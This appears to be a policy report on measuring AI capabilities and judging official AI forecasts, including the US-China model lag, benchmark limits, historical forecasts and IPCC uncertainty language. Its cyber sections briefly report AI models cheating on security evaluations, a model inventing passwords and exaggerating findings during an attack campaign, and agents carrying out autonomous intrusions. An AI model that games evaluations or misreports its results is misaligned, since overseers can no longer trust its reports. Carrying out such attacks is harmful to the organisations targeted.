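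A reader could pick two rows that show China catching up, or two others that show it falling behind. Part of the difference comes from the date on which the lag is counted. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro (the numbers that make up the trained model) on 4 November, the model was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, which had the same score. By 3 December Raschka's figure had risen to 93 days, although neither model had changed. A lag counted this way grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, and then it drops.

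Barry's figure also includes the time that passed after GLM-5.3's release. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's index, between GPT-5.4 (157), released in March, and GPT-5.5 (162), released in April. Measured in October, the lag was therefore six to seven months. But when GLM-5.3 came out in August, the lag was only four or five months, about the same as for GLM-5.2 in June. Mantell and Stewart add that some scores on the index come from only a few tests.

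The choice of benchmarks matters more. On GPQA Diamond, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%, so a reader who saw only that test would conclude there was no gap. On PortBench, a private CAISI benchmark in which a model must rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8 and 78.0% for GPT-5.5. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, had placed its coding ability between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. Because PortBench is private, its results deserve more trust than those of a public test.

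CAISI combines its benchmarks into one scale with item response theory, a statistical method that jointly estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty. A lead of 400 points on this scale multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise an even chance to 91%. The size of the lead depends on which tasks are included. Using a different set of tasks, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models (those anyone can download) lagged by an average of four months in the first months of 2026. CAISI's figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro that spring was eight months.

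A model can be close to the frontier in general but far from it in one field. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the frontier when it came out in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests on 41 recent weaknesses in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choice on the target, the most serious result in this kind of attack. The most capable models did so on 20 of the 41 on average.

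CAISI ran the American models with some of their safeguards switched off. This is the right comparison for a government that wants to know who leads in the technology, but it exaggerates the American models' lead for a government worried about criminals. Criminals normally face those safeguards when they use an American model, while GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to develop an attack.

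Raschka and Barry compare open-weight models with closed ones, not China with the United States. The two comparisons give similar answers only because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed models are American. Among open-weight models, China was ahead. Raschka found that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, about three months further back than Kimi K3.1 Pro. He also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Export controls are supposed to limit what Chinese organisations can do with private models too, which a test of released models can't measure.

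There is no sign that the American agency exaggerated the American lead over GLM-5.2, though it might be expected to, given its duty to promote American AI. AISI also matched the model with Opus 4.6 on its short cybersecurity tasks. AISI's longer figure of seven months comes from its simulated networks, which it considers weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

Even if officials agreed on the number of months, they would be unsure how large a difference in ability the lead represents. With a six-month lead, a country's models can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as its rival's if the time horizon at the frontier doubles every eight months, and 2.4 times as long if it doubles every 4.7 months. China could therefore stay six months behind while the difference in ability grew, if the doubling sped up.

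None of these estimates shows whether the chip controls work. Supporters may cite an eight-month lag as proof that they do, and critics a three-month lag as proof that they don't. Both would need to know how far Chinese companies would have got with more chips, and nobody can learn that by testing a finished model.

### High scores and useful work

Governments also use test scores to predict what AI will do for offices and public services. Epoch AI compared models' test scores with how well they did its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives three reasons why a model may do better on benchmarks than at a job. Benchmark designers often want to compare new models with old ones, not with people. They also prefer tasks that are easy to mark. Finally, developers sometimes train their models for the test.

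In October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got its own workspace, roughly the information a new employee would get, and one attempt without human help. The two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% of the available marks. They did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis.

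In November, Hong (2026) reported on a trial of six newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of them met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. The two strongest were roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the office tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more. An agency choosing between them by index score would have seen little reason to prefer either.

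This is a small trial at one unusual employer, whose staff set the standard and graded the work. Human employees can also ask a colleague what a task means, and they can usually revise a first draft. The models' results therefore fit the claim "AI can replace this researcher" much better than the claim "AI can help this researcher". To test the second claim, Epoch AI would have to let people and models work together.

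The Center for AI Safety's benchmark of paid freelance projects supports the same conclusion. Human judges compare the AI's work with what a professional delivered. The center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that in July 2026 the best model, Fable 5, matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of the projects, so a client would have been worse off with the AI on about five projects in six. But the best result was 2.5% when the benchmark first appeared, and an official who planned around that figure would have missed a sixfold rise. Some of the rise may be due to better tools for the models.

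*The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) concludes that public bodies should keep testing AI systems in actual use, with pilot projects, randomised trials and regular quality checks. It describes how a leading law school almost signed a licence that prohibited any "test or review" of an AI product, but got the clause removed at the last minute. American federal agencies could not properly accept such a term, because they already have to test high-impact AI under realistic conditions before they use it.

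### When tests understate ability

People who worry about dangerous AI can fairly reply that a failed test may only show that the tester stopped too soon. In AISI's cybersecurity exercises, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when they could use 10 million tokens or more. Those tasks would all have counted as failures under the 2.5 million token limit used to estimate the doubling times. No model got through the simulated company network with fewer than 30 million tokens.

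A high score may be wrong too. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cybersecurity evaluations, so testers need to check how a model reached its answer before counting it as a success.

Whether a model's best attempt is the right result to cite depends on the claim. A model that decides applications for benefits has to be right almost every time, so a tester who reports only its best attempt will mislead the agency. For a warning about hacking, the best attempt is the relevant result, because an attacker can try again after a failure and needs to succeed only once.

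AISI describes the lag of open-weight models behind the frontier as time to prepare, when defenders can use the best closed models before everyone has similar abilities without safeguards. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test of GLM-5.3, which Barry had placed six to seven months behind. The model studied security fixes that had not yet reached users and used them to build working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each.

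## How official statements about AI have held up

In April 2026, two British ministers wrote that AI's abilities were doubling every four months, which was a claim about the recent past. Governments also predict what AI will or won't be able to do years ahead, and some of those predictions are now old enough to check.

### Judging an old statement fairly

People often remember a forecast in a stronger form than its author gave it. In 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work that a man can do, which became one of the field's most quoted mistakes. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, points out that in the same passage Simon expected people to keep an advantage in rough manual work, some problem-solving and face-to-face services. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted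 Marvin Minsky making an even bolder forecast, that a machine would match an average human within three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald".

Judging an official statement fairly starts with its exact wording and scope. "Computers cannot translate" could be false while "computers cannot translate Russian physics papers without an editor" is true. The deadline also matters, because a forecast that something will happen by 2030 has not failed in 2026. If a forecast includes a probability, a single outcome rarely settles whether it was right, since events with a 30% chance should happen three times in ten.

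Anyone judging an official statement also has to ignore what people learned only later. An official who overlooked published test results made a worse mistake than one surprised by a new invention, even if their forecasts were equally far off. What the government did because of the statement matters too. Officials can do a lot of harm by concluding too much from a correct forecast, and a wrong date does little harm if the policy made sense anyway.

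### Machine translation in 1966

By 1964 the US Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had funded research on machine translation, mostly from Russian, for about ten years. They asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and it set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) defined machine translation as producing a useful translation without any human translator or editor. The committee found that, by that definition, there had been "no machine translation of general scientific text", and it saw none "in immediate prospect". It could not rule out a sudden success but thought one "very unlikely".

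The committee had good evidence. In one study, people who read raw machine translations of Russian physics papers had 29% lower comprehension and read 21% more slowly than people who read human translations. One system translated "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets". Human editing improved the results, but when Georgetown University tried it, the work took slightly longer than ordinary translation and cost more. There was also no shortage of translators. About 500 were looking for work through the US Employment Service in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator.

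ALPAC's forecast was right, because useful machine translation of general scientific text without an editor took decades to arrive. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, agrees that the committee had reason to be sceptical, but criticises it for considering only the needs of American scientists and agencies. Businesses had other uses for translation and worked in other languages. He also objects to the committee's comparison of machine translations from the 1960s with more readable ones from a 1954 demonstration, because the 1954 system had been built to handle only a small set of sentences.

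According to Hutchins, the ALPAC report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years and convinced much of the public that the idea was hopeless. The report had not called it hopeless. It quoted Victor Yngve, who led MIT's translation project and was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible. Before publication, the committee's chairman, John Pierce, also recommended spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. The academy had asked him for the statement because it feared that people who read only the report would end that research too.

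Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that only a few American institutions still had translation projects. Hutchins adds that some had closed before ALPAC reported and that others survived into the 1970s, so the committee was not responsible for the whole decline. But many people had turned the conclusion that machine translation would not succeed soon into a belief that it never would, which nothing in ALPAC's evidence supported.

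### Lighthill on chess and general intelligence

Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, for an outsider's view of AI. The American AI pioneer John McCarthy notes in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that the council wanted help deciding which research to fund. Lighthill spent two months on the task and called the result a "highly personal view".

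He divided the field into practical automation, computer models of the brain, and a "bridge" between the two that consisted mainly of building robots. He thought the first two had made respectable progress but the bridge was failing, mainly because of the "combinatorial explosion." As a program has to deal with more facts, the number of ways to combine them grows so fast that extra computing power hardly helps.

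James Lighthill used chess as a test case. In *Artificial Intelligence*, his part of the report, he wrote that the best programs had reached only "experienced amateur" standard, comparable to county club players in England, and that masters beat them easily. He attributed most of the programs' success to the people who had written the rules they used to judge positions, with the computer contributing speed. He also wrote that programs that learned from experience were not considered applicable to chess at the time.

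This was a sound description of chess programs in 1972, and Lighthill did not predict when one would beat a champion. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, used much the same approach, a very fast search guided by rules that people had largely designed. AlphaZero, which taught itself to play, did not beat one of the best conventional programs until 2017.

Lighthill was also right that general systems able to learn and handle a large body of knowledge would not arrive in the twentieth century. He was less reliable on narrower tasks. He called recognising handwritten characters "completely out of reach", but by the late 1990s American banks were using neural networks, programs that learn from examples, to read handwritten cheques.

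Lighthill's forecasts held up better than those of many of his contemporaries. Respected scientists had written to him that an all-purpose, human-scale intelligence was possible in the 1980s. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, cited by Muehlhauser, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years. Lighthill told an interviewer in 1986 that AI had developed "very much as I forecast", according to Agar's *What is science for?* (2020). Agar also found that the research council had given Lighthill's apparently independent report a preliminary steer.

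An overview in a later edition of the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) blames the report for a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. The size of the effect is hard to establish. Muehlhauser found that some histories date the first "AI winter", a period of low funding and interest, to about 1973, while another describes the decade from 1975 as a boom for the field. The Science Research Council had published the report with four commentaries, so its officials knew that experts disagreed.

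Lighthill refused to speculate about anything after 2000 because he thought that period too uncertain to guide decisions about research. That was honest, but it limited what the council could conclude. A forecast that general AI would not arrive within 25 years is a poor reason to stop basic research, which may take longer than that to produce useful results.

### Targets that people treated as forecasts

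In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The project produced experimental machines that ran many logical operations at once, but not the general reasoning and conversation that its planners had hoped for. Japan's goals had already become a premise for spending elsewhere before anyone had seen the technology work. American companies formed a research consortium in response, and the plan also encouraged Britain to start the Alvey Programme, which brought money back to AI research.

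In its November 2017 budget, the British government said it wanted fully self-driving cars, with no human operator, on the roads by 2021. It missed that target, and Parliament passed the main law for approving such cars, the Automated Vehicles Act, only in 2024.

Neither government had stated a probability, and a minister may choose an ambitious date to hurry companies and departments along. But a city that had planned its bus routes around driverless cars in 2021 would have made an expensive mistake. Law reform commissions spent 2018 to 2022 working out who should be responsible when a car drives itself, and their work was useful even though the cars were late. A government can keep an ambitious target and still protect people who plan around it by publishing how likely it thinks it is to meet the target.

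### The White House report of October 2016

In *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a committee of President Obama's science and technology council defined general AI as a system at least as capable as a person "across the full range of cognitive tasks". The committee agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI "will not be achieved for at least decades". It concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI should have "little impact on current policy". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, reproduced the committee's main passages on the subject in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*.

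"At least decades" means 2036 at the earliest, so the forecast has not failed yet. Models now outperform most specialists at some intellectual tasks, but in a November 2026 trial, no model met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on any task.

The committee was still more certain than its evidence justified. It cited a survey in which half the AI researchers gave human-level AI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. Someone who believes that would normally also see a substantial chance of it arriving before 2036. The committee also knew that the pace of progress had surprised experts. On one well-known image recognition test, the best system's error rate had fallen from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, below the human rate of 5%.

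The committee's policy advice depended less on the date than on its argument that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It wanted the government to address existing problems of security, privacy and safety, and to fund research on long-term ones. This position was easy to defend in 2016, when few people were proposing other policies.

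The premise that the policies would be the same whether or not the danger is real is much harder to defend now. An agreement with China to slow down automated AI research would be very costly, and hardly anyone would want it if the danger were imaginary. The premise therefore became doubtful long before the date in the forecast, and an official who checked only whether general AI had arrived would have missed this.

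The committee relayed some milestones that researchers had suggested watching for. One was a robot that could do the full range of routine housework as well as a person. Another was a single method for applications that had previously required several, and a third was learning that carried over to new kinds of task. Robots have not reached the first, but large language models have arguably reached the other two, since one model can translate, write software and answer medical questions. If the government had promised to review its policy when any of these milestones was reached, the review would have been due years ago.

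A follow-up White House report predicted that machines would match or exceed people at more and more tasks over the next 20 years. That has held up well so far, but it was a safer forecast because it did not specify which tasks or how soon.

### Britain's warnings about AI and hacking

Forecasts from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, are easier to check because they use a probability yardstick, a table that ties words such as "unlikely" to numerical ranges. The ranges below are approximate, and the examples come from the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025.

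| Term | Probability | What the NCSC applied it to |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% | Universal access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Not used |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Critical systems becoming more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, if defences lag or stay the same |
| Likely | 55–75% | Technical surprise |
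| Highly likely | 80–90% | More states and other groups gaining AI-enabled hacking tools |
| Almost certain | 95% or more | AI making parts of an intrusion more effective and efficient |

In an earlier assessment, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024), the NCSC judged that "more advanced uses" of AI in hacking were unlikely before 2025. The agency did not define these uses precisely, but the cases that became public in 2024 broadly fit the forecast. That February, for example, Microsoft and OpenAI reported that state-backed hackers were using chatbots for research, translation and basic coding.

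The 2024 forecast also assumed that there would be no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI", an assumption the NCSC sensibly advised keeping under review. But officials could not tell when the assumption had failed from the NCSC's definition of the term, an advanced system with a transformative impact on society. For example, someone who wanted to defend the forecast could say that the late-2024 models that reasoned at length before answering were such a breakthrough, or that they were not, depending on what happened next.

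In its May 2025 assessment, the NCSC judged the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" unlikely in the period to 2027, which means a chance of about 30%. In the earlier example of hospital computers, protecting them was worth the cost at any probability above 5%. But the NCSC then wrote that "Skilled cyber actors will need to remain in the loop", without giving a probability. An official who copied only that sentence into a briefing would have presented a chance of about 30% as zero. Someone who read only the six key judgements at the front would have missed both the forecast and the warning of technical surprise.

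#### Has it happened?

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. By Anthropic's estimate, the model did 80–90% of the work, including finding weaknesses, stealing passwords and moving from one machine to another. People intervened at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Only a few attacks succeeded, and Claude sometimes invented passwords or exaggerated its findings. Anthropic published few technical details that outsiders could check.

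If that account is right, the NCSC's forecast still held at that point, because people were still involved. A more detailed part of the 2024 assessment held up less well. The NCSC had expected that, over two years, AI would give highly capable states only "minimal uplift" in moving through a network after breaking in, but Claude was doing much of that work before the two years were over.

Simulations soon went further. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview took over AISI's undefended test network without human help.

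The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face comes closest to the event in the NCSC's forecast, because OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw and attacked a real company with no criminal or spy directing them. It probably counts as that event if the NCSC meant "advanced attack" to include any intrusion that uses an unknown flaw and runs from start to finish without a person in control.

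But the NCSC was writing about hostile states and criminals, and its next sentence was about the people who carry out attacks. It more likely meant an operation that such a group launches on purpose and leaves entirely to AI. Neither the Chinese campaign nor the Hugging Face break-in is an example of that, so what the NCSC probably meant has not clearly happened. The deadline is also unclear, because "to 2027" could mean the start of that year, a few weeks away, or the end of it.

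In March 2025, two months before the NCSC's assessment, METR estimated that the length of software tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, it would grow about sevenfold in the 20 months from May 2025 to the end of 2026. At the rate AISI later estimated for hacking tasks, a doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow about 19-fold. The trend METR published was a good reason not to call full automation a remote chance, and the NCSC did not call it one. But the trend was not strong enough to show that 30% was too low, because completing longer test tasks does not necessarily mean AI can successfully attack defended networks.

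### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score measures how far a stated probability was from what happened. If p is the probability, and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

(p − o)²

Lower scores are better. The NCSC's forecast, taken as 30%, would score (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if the event happens and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

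A single poor score, such as 0.49, is little evidence of how good a forecaster is. Suppose the NCSC calls ten events unlikely and three happen. Its average score is then (3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09) / 10 = 0.21, the best possible from giving all ten the same probability. If seven happen, the average is 0.37, and the NCSC would have scored better by saying 50% each time.

The score also discourages false confidence. If the NCSC believed an event had a 30% chance but called it a remote chance, at 5%, it would score 0.90 if the event happened and almost 0 if it did not. Over many such events it would average about 0.27, compared with 0.21 if it stated its real belief. No one can score the White House's "at least decades" because the committee gave no probability.

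### How independent forecasters have done

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records, about threats to humanity. Its article *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had been settled. On four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the progress that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts had given it 24.6%.

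The largest surprise came in July 2025, when AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The superforecasters had put the chance at 2.3% and the experts at 8.6%, which gives very bad Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84. However, the four AI questions were not independent tests of the forecasters, because all four depended on progress in the same kind of model. Anyone who underestimated that progress was likely to get all of them wrong.

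The forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in two climate technologies. They expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much in 2024 as the machines actually captured, and hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. An official who raised all their technology forecasts to correct for the AI results would have made the climate forecasts less accurate.

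Across all the settled questions, individual forecasters did no better than two simple methods: assuming that nothing would change, or that the current trend would continue. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than extending the trend. Governments should therefore compare any expert's forecast about AI with a simple extension of past results, and ask the expert to explain any difference. The institute also found that people who were more accurate in the short run did not hold consistently different views about long-term dangers, so officials can't use these results to decide which experts to trust about the risk of human extinction.

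Forecasts for 2025 turned out better. Epoch AI reviewed the predictions of 421 people who had answered an online survey about that year.

| Subject | Value at the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, research tasks in machine learning (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
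| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, difficult mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters had some advantages over the 2022 group. They were looking only a year ahead, and OpenAI's new model, o3, had already raised some of the starting scores (to 24% on FrontierMath, for example). Many also worked in AI and expected very fast progress. Half of them thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Even so, they were 20 percentage points too low on hacking, the subject of the NCSC's forecast. Some who explained their reasoning had not extended the existing trend, and others had expected companies to avoid publishing high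 scores that might look dangerous.

The forecasters were less accurate about effects outside the laboratory. Revenue was almost double their forecast, while public concern rose much less than they had expected. They also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave 60% for hacking, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings, which gives Brier scores of 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. They average about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone by, and the outcomes depended on OpenAI's assessment of its own products.

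Larger surveys of AI researchers show how easily a good record can mislead. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares two surveys that asked about the same 32 milestones. The forecasts 352 experts made in 2016 looked excellent in 2023. Six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six later, and the experts had correctly predicted that AI would write a good high school history essay in 2023.

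Nine milestones came earlier than experts had forecast in the second survey, in the summer of 2022, and none came later. ChatGPT reached five of the nine about three months after the survey, although the experts had expected these to take between four and ten years. Some of the nine had already happened before the survey began. For example, AI had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the median expert in 2022 expected that to happen in 2027.

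Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard problem and repeat it whenever someone asks. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical predicted date moved back by three years. If he is right, the 2016 group was partly lucky, because the advances it expected within a few years happened to arrive on time. Its more distant forecasts now look poor. It did not expect AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals until 2066, but AI reached that level by 2026.

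The wording of a question can also change the answer by decades. In 2016 the median expert expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. When researchers asked instead about automating every occupation, the median answer was 2138. A government that received only one of these answers would not have known how weakly the experts held it.

### What the mistakes have in common

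Officials were usually better at describing the AI of their own time than at judging how quickly it would change. ALPAC was right about the translations it tested, and Lighthill was right about the chess programs of 1972. The planners of the Fifth Generation project and of Britain's driverless cars expected working products too soon, while the superforecasters of 2022 underestimated models that were already improving quickly.

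Many of the statements also left out details that later readers needed to judge them. The NCSC did not define "advanced", Britain did not specify how many driverless cars would meet its target, and the White House gave no probability. People who used the statements often made them simpler and stronger, as when ALPAC's doubts about machine translation in the near future became a belief that it had failed for good.

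A list of famous mistakes can't show how often officials are wrong about AI, or whether they more often overestimate or underestimate it. People remember ALPAC and the 2021 target because they make good stories, and forget dull forecasts that came true. Even a large collection of forecasts can be unrepresentative. Muehlhauser examined a widely used set of AI forecasts and found that about 70% came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of 1990s futurists, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

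To learn how reliable a government body is, someone would have to score all its forecasts, including the boring ones. The NCSC could score its own because it states probabilities, but each of its two AI assessments contains only one "unlikely" judgement. Five of the six key judgements from May 2025 include the words "almost certainly", often about something hard to get wrong, such as AI continuing to help hackers. A forecaster can get an excellent Brier score with such statements while giving readers little information.

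If events the NCSC judges "unlikely" each have a 30% chance of happening, about six out of 20 drawn from all its work should happen. If the events were independent, ten or more would happen only about 5% of the time, so that result would be a good reason to doubt the NCSC's judgement. It would be weaker evidence if all 20 were about AI, because one unexpected advance could make many of them happen at once.

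## What climate assessment shows about advice by consensus

The AI panels are too new for anyone to judge their record, but some projections by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) are now old enough to compare with what happened. Two UN bodies founded the IPCC in 1988 to tell governments what researchers know about global warming. It does no research of its own. Its authors instead assess published studies.

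### From outline to approved summary

Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), experts first meet to draft an outline, a step known as scoping. Member governments then decide whether they want the report and agree on its contents, timetable and budget. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and an elected bureau selects from the nominees. The bureau aims for a range of scientific views and regions, and each team normally includes at least two people from developing countries.

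Outside experts comment on the first draft of an IPCC report, and governments join them for the second. Each chapter normally has two to four review editors, who help to keep it balanced and may not write or review the material they oversee. Once the report is final, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so a sceptical reader can look up an objection and see why the authors rejected it. For the 2021 report on physical science, 234 authors dealt with more than 78,000 comments.

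Finally, government delegates go through the summary for policymakers line by line with the authors, usually for a week, until nobody objects. They accept the much longer chapters as a whole, without negotiating the wording.

### What approval buys and what it costs

A government that has agreed to every sentence of a summary will find it awkward to dispute the science later in treaty talks. De Pryck, who observed IPCC sessions for eight years, describes this shared ownership in *Governmental Approval* as one of the main reasons policymakers accept the reports. Campaigners have also used the approved summaries as evidence in court. Most of the delegates' comments make the text clearer, and some bring abstract statements closer to reality.

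Approving an IPCC summary doesn't bind a government to it. Approval makes the text embarrassing to disown, which matters only to governments that mind the embarrassment. In 2018 the United States approved the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming, then had the minutes record that its approval "should not be understood as U.S. endorsement" of all the findings. Later that year it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in refusing to "welcome" the report at the UN climate talks. On 7 January 2026 the US announced that it was leaving the IPCC, according to Columbia Law School's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations* (2026).

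The drawback of consensus is that governments can keep unwelcome findings out. In 2014 they fought over a graph of emissions from richer and poorer groups of countries and a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol had worked, both of which were relevant to the negotiations for the Paris Agreement. Some frustrated authors said the result was a summary by policymakers rather than for them. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that during talks on the most recent synthesis report, Finland wanted to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia objected and the line stayed out.

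The authors have some power too. Governments can hardly change a sentence against the authors' will without a scandal. When delegates came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice in 2014, the authors threatened to resign and got a compromise. But governments can delete a sentence more easily than they can falsify it, so an official can trust what an approved summary contains but should look in the chapters for what it leaves out.

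### Two scales for uncertainty

Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out the IPCC's system for expressing uncertainty in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. The system has two scales. Confidence reflects how good and consistent the evidence is and how much experts agree, and has five levels from "very low" to "very high". Likelihood is a probability, expressed in seven terms from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain".

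The difference matters because the same probability can rest on very different knowledge. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times may be sure that it has a 50% chance of landing heads, while someone who has never seen the coin might say 50% only because they have no better estimate. Under the guidance, authors should not write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know. If the evidence is too weak to assign even a level of confidence, they should describe it directly, for example as "limited evidence, low agreement".

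The IPCC's likelihood terms overlap. "Likely" covers everything from 66% to 100%, so an event with a 95% chance is both likely and very likely. In the British yardstick, "likely" means 55–75%, so an official who reads both bodies' reports has to remember which scale each report uses.

Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become too sure of it, so they suggest that each author write down an estimate before the discussion starts. They ask authors to report unlikely but severe outcomes, because a small chance of disaster can matter more to a decision than the most probable result.

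Dethier (2023) points out in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* that IPCC authors calculate likelihoods with two kinds of statistics, which define probability differently. He concludes that an IPCC likelihood expresses only how compatible the evidence is with a statement, according to some method. Anyone using one as the p in the cost-loss rule should first find out how it was calculated.

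### How readers understand the words

*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) reports an experiment in which 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois read 13 sentences, most of them taken directly from the IPCC's 2007 report. The volunteers estimated the probability that each sentence's authors had in mind, along with the lowest and highest values that seemed consistent with the sentence. One group saw only the sentences, and a second could click to open the IPCC's table of probability terms. The other two groups saw a numerical range beside the probability term in every sentence. One of these groups saw the IPCC's own ranges, and the other saw narrower ones.

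The table compares the IPCC's definitions with the median estimates. The "words only" column includes the people who could open the table.

| Term | IPCC's meaning | Median estimate, words only | Median estimate, numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 67% | 70% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Not tested | Not tested |
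| Unlikely | 0–33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 33% | 17% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Not tested | Not tested |

When the sentences gave no numbers, the typical reader saw no difference between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. The IPCC's table defining the terms hardly helped. Among people who could open it, 13.5% of the ranges they gave fell entirely within the IPCC's definitions, compared with 6.1% among people who couldn't. Putting numbers in the sentences worked better, but the share of best estimates outside the definitions fell only from 53% to 41%.

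Three of the six sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" contained a double negative, which might have confused people. But Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a later study that found the same pattern in 24 countries and 17 languages. In almost 11,000 responses, people everywhere took the IPCC's probability terms to mean values closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Readers interpreted the terms as the IPCC did 27% of the time, and 40% when they also saw the numbers, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*. Budescu recommends printing a range beside every term and moving the boundaries closer to ordinary usage, so that the terms no longer overlap.

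These volunteers were members of the public, and officials who read such reports for a living may do better. But many ministers lack that practice, as do most of the journalists who tell voters what a report found. A minister who takes "very likely" to mean 70% will prepare too little for a danger that the authors put above 90%, and one who takes "very unlikely" to mean 33% will spend too much on a danger that they put below 10%.

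### Whether consensus understates the danger

In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to make cautious predictions. They reviewed comparisons of past predictions with later observations and found that scientists had underpredicted several important effects of warming, particularly in the IPCC's reports on physical science. They argued that because scientists value restraint and scepticism, they demand more evidence for a dramatic result than for an undramatic one, and lose more respect for a colleague who overstates a danger than for one who understates it.

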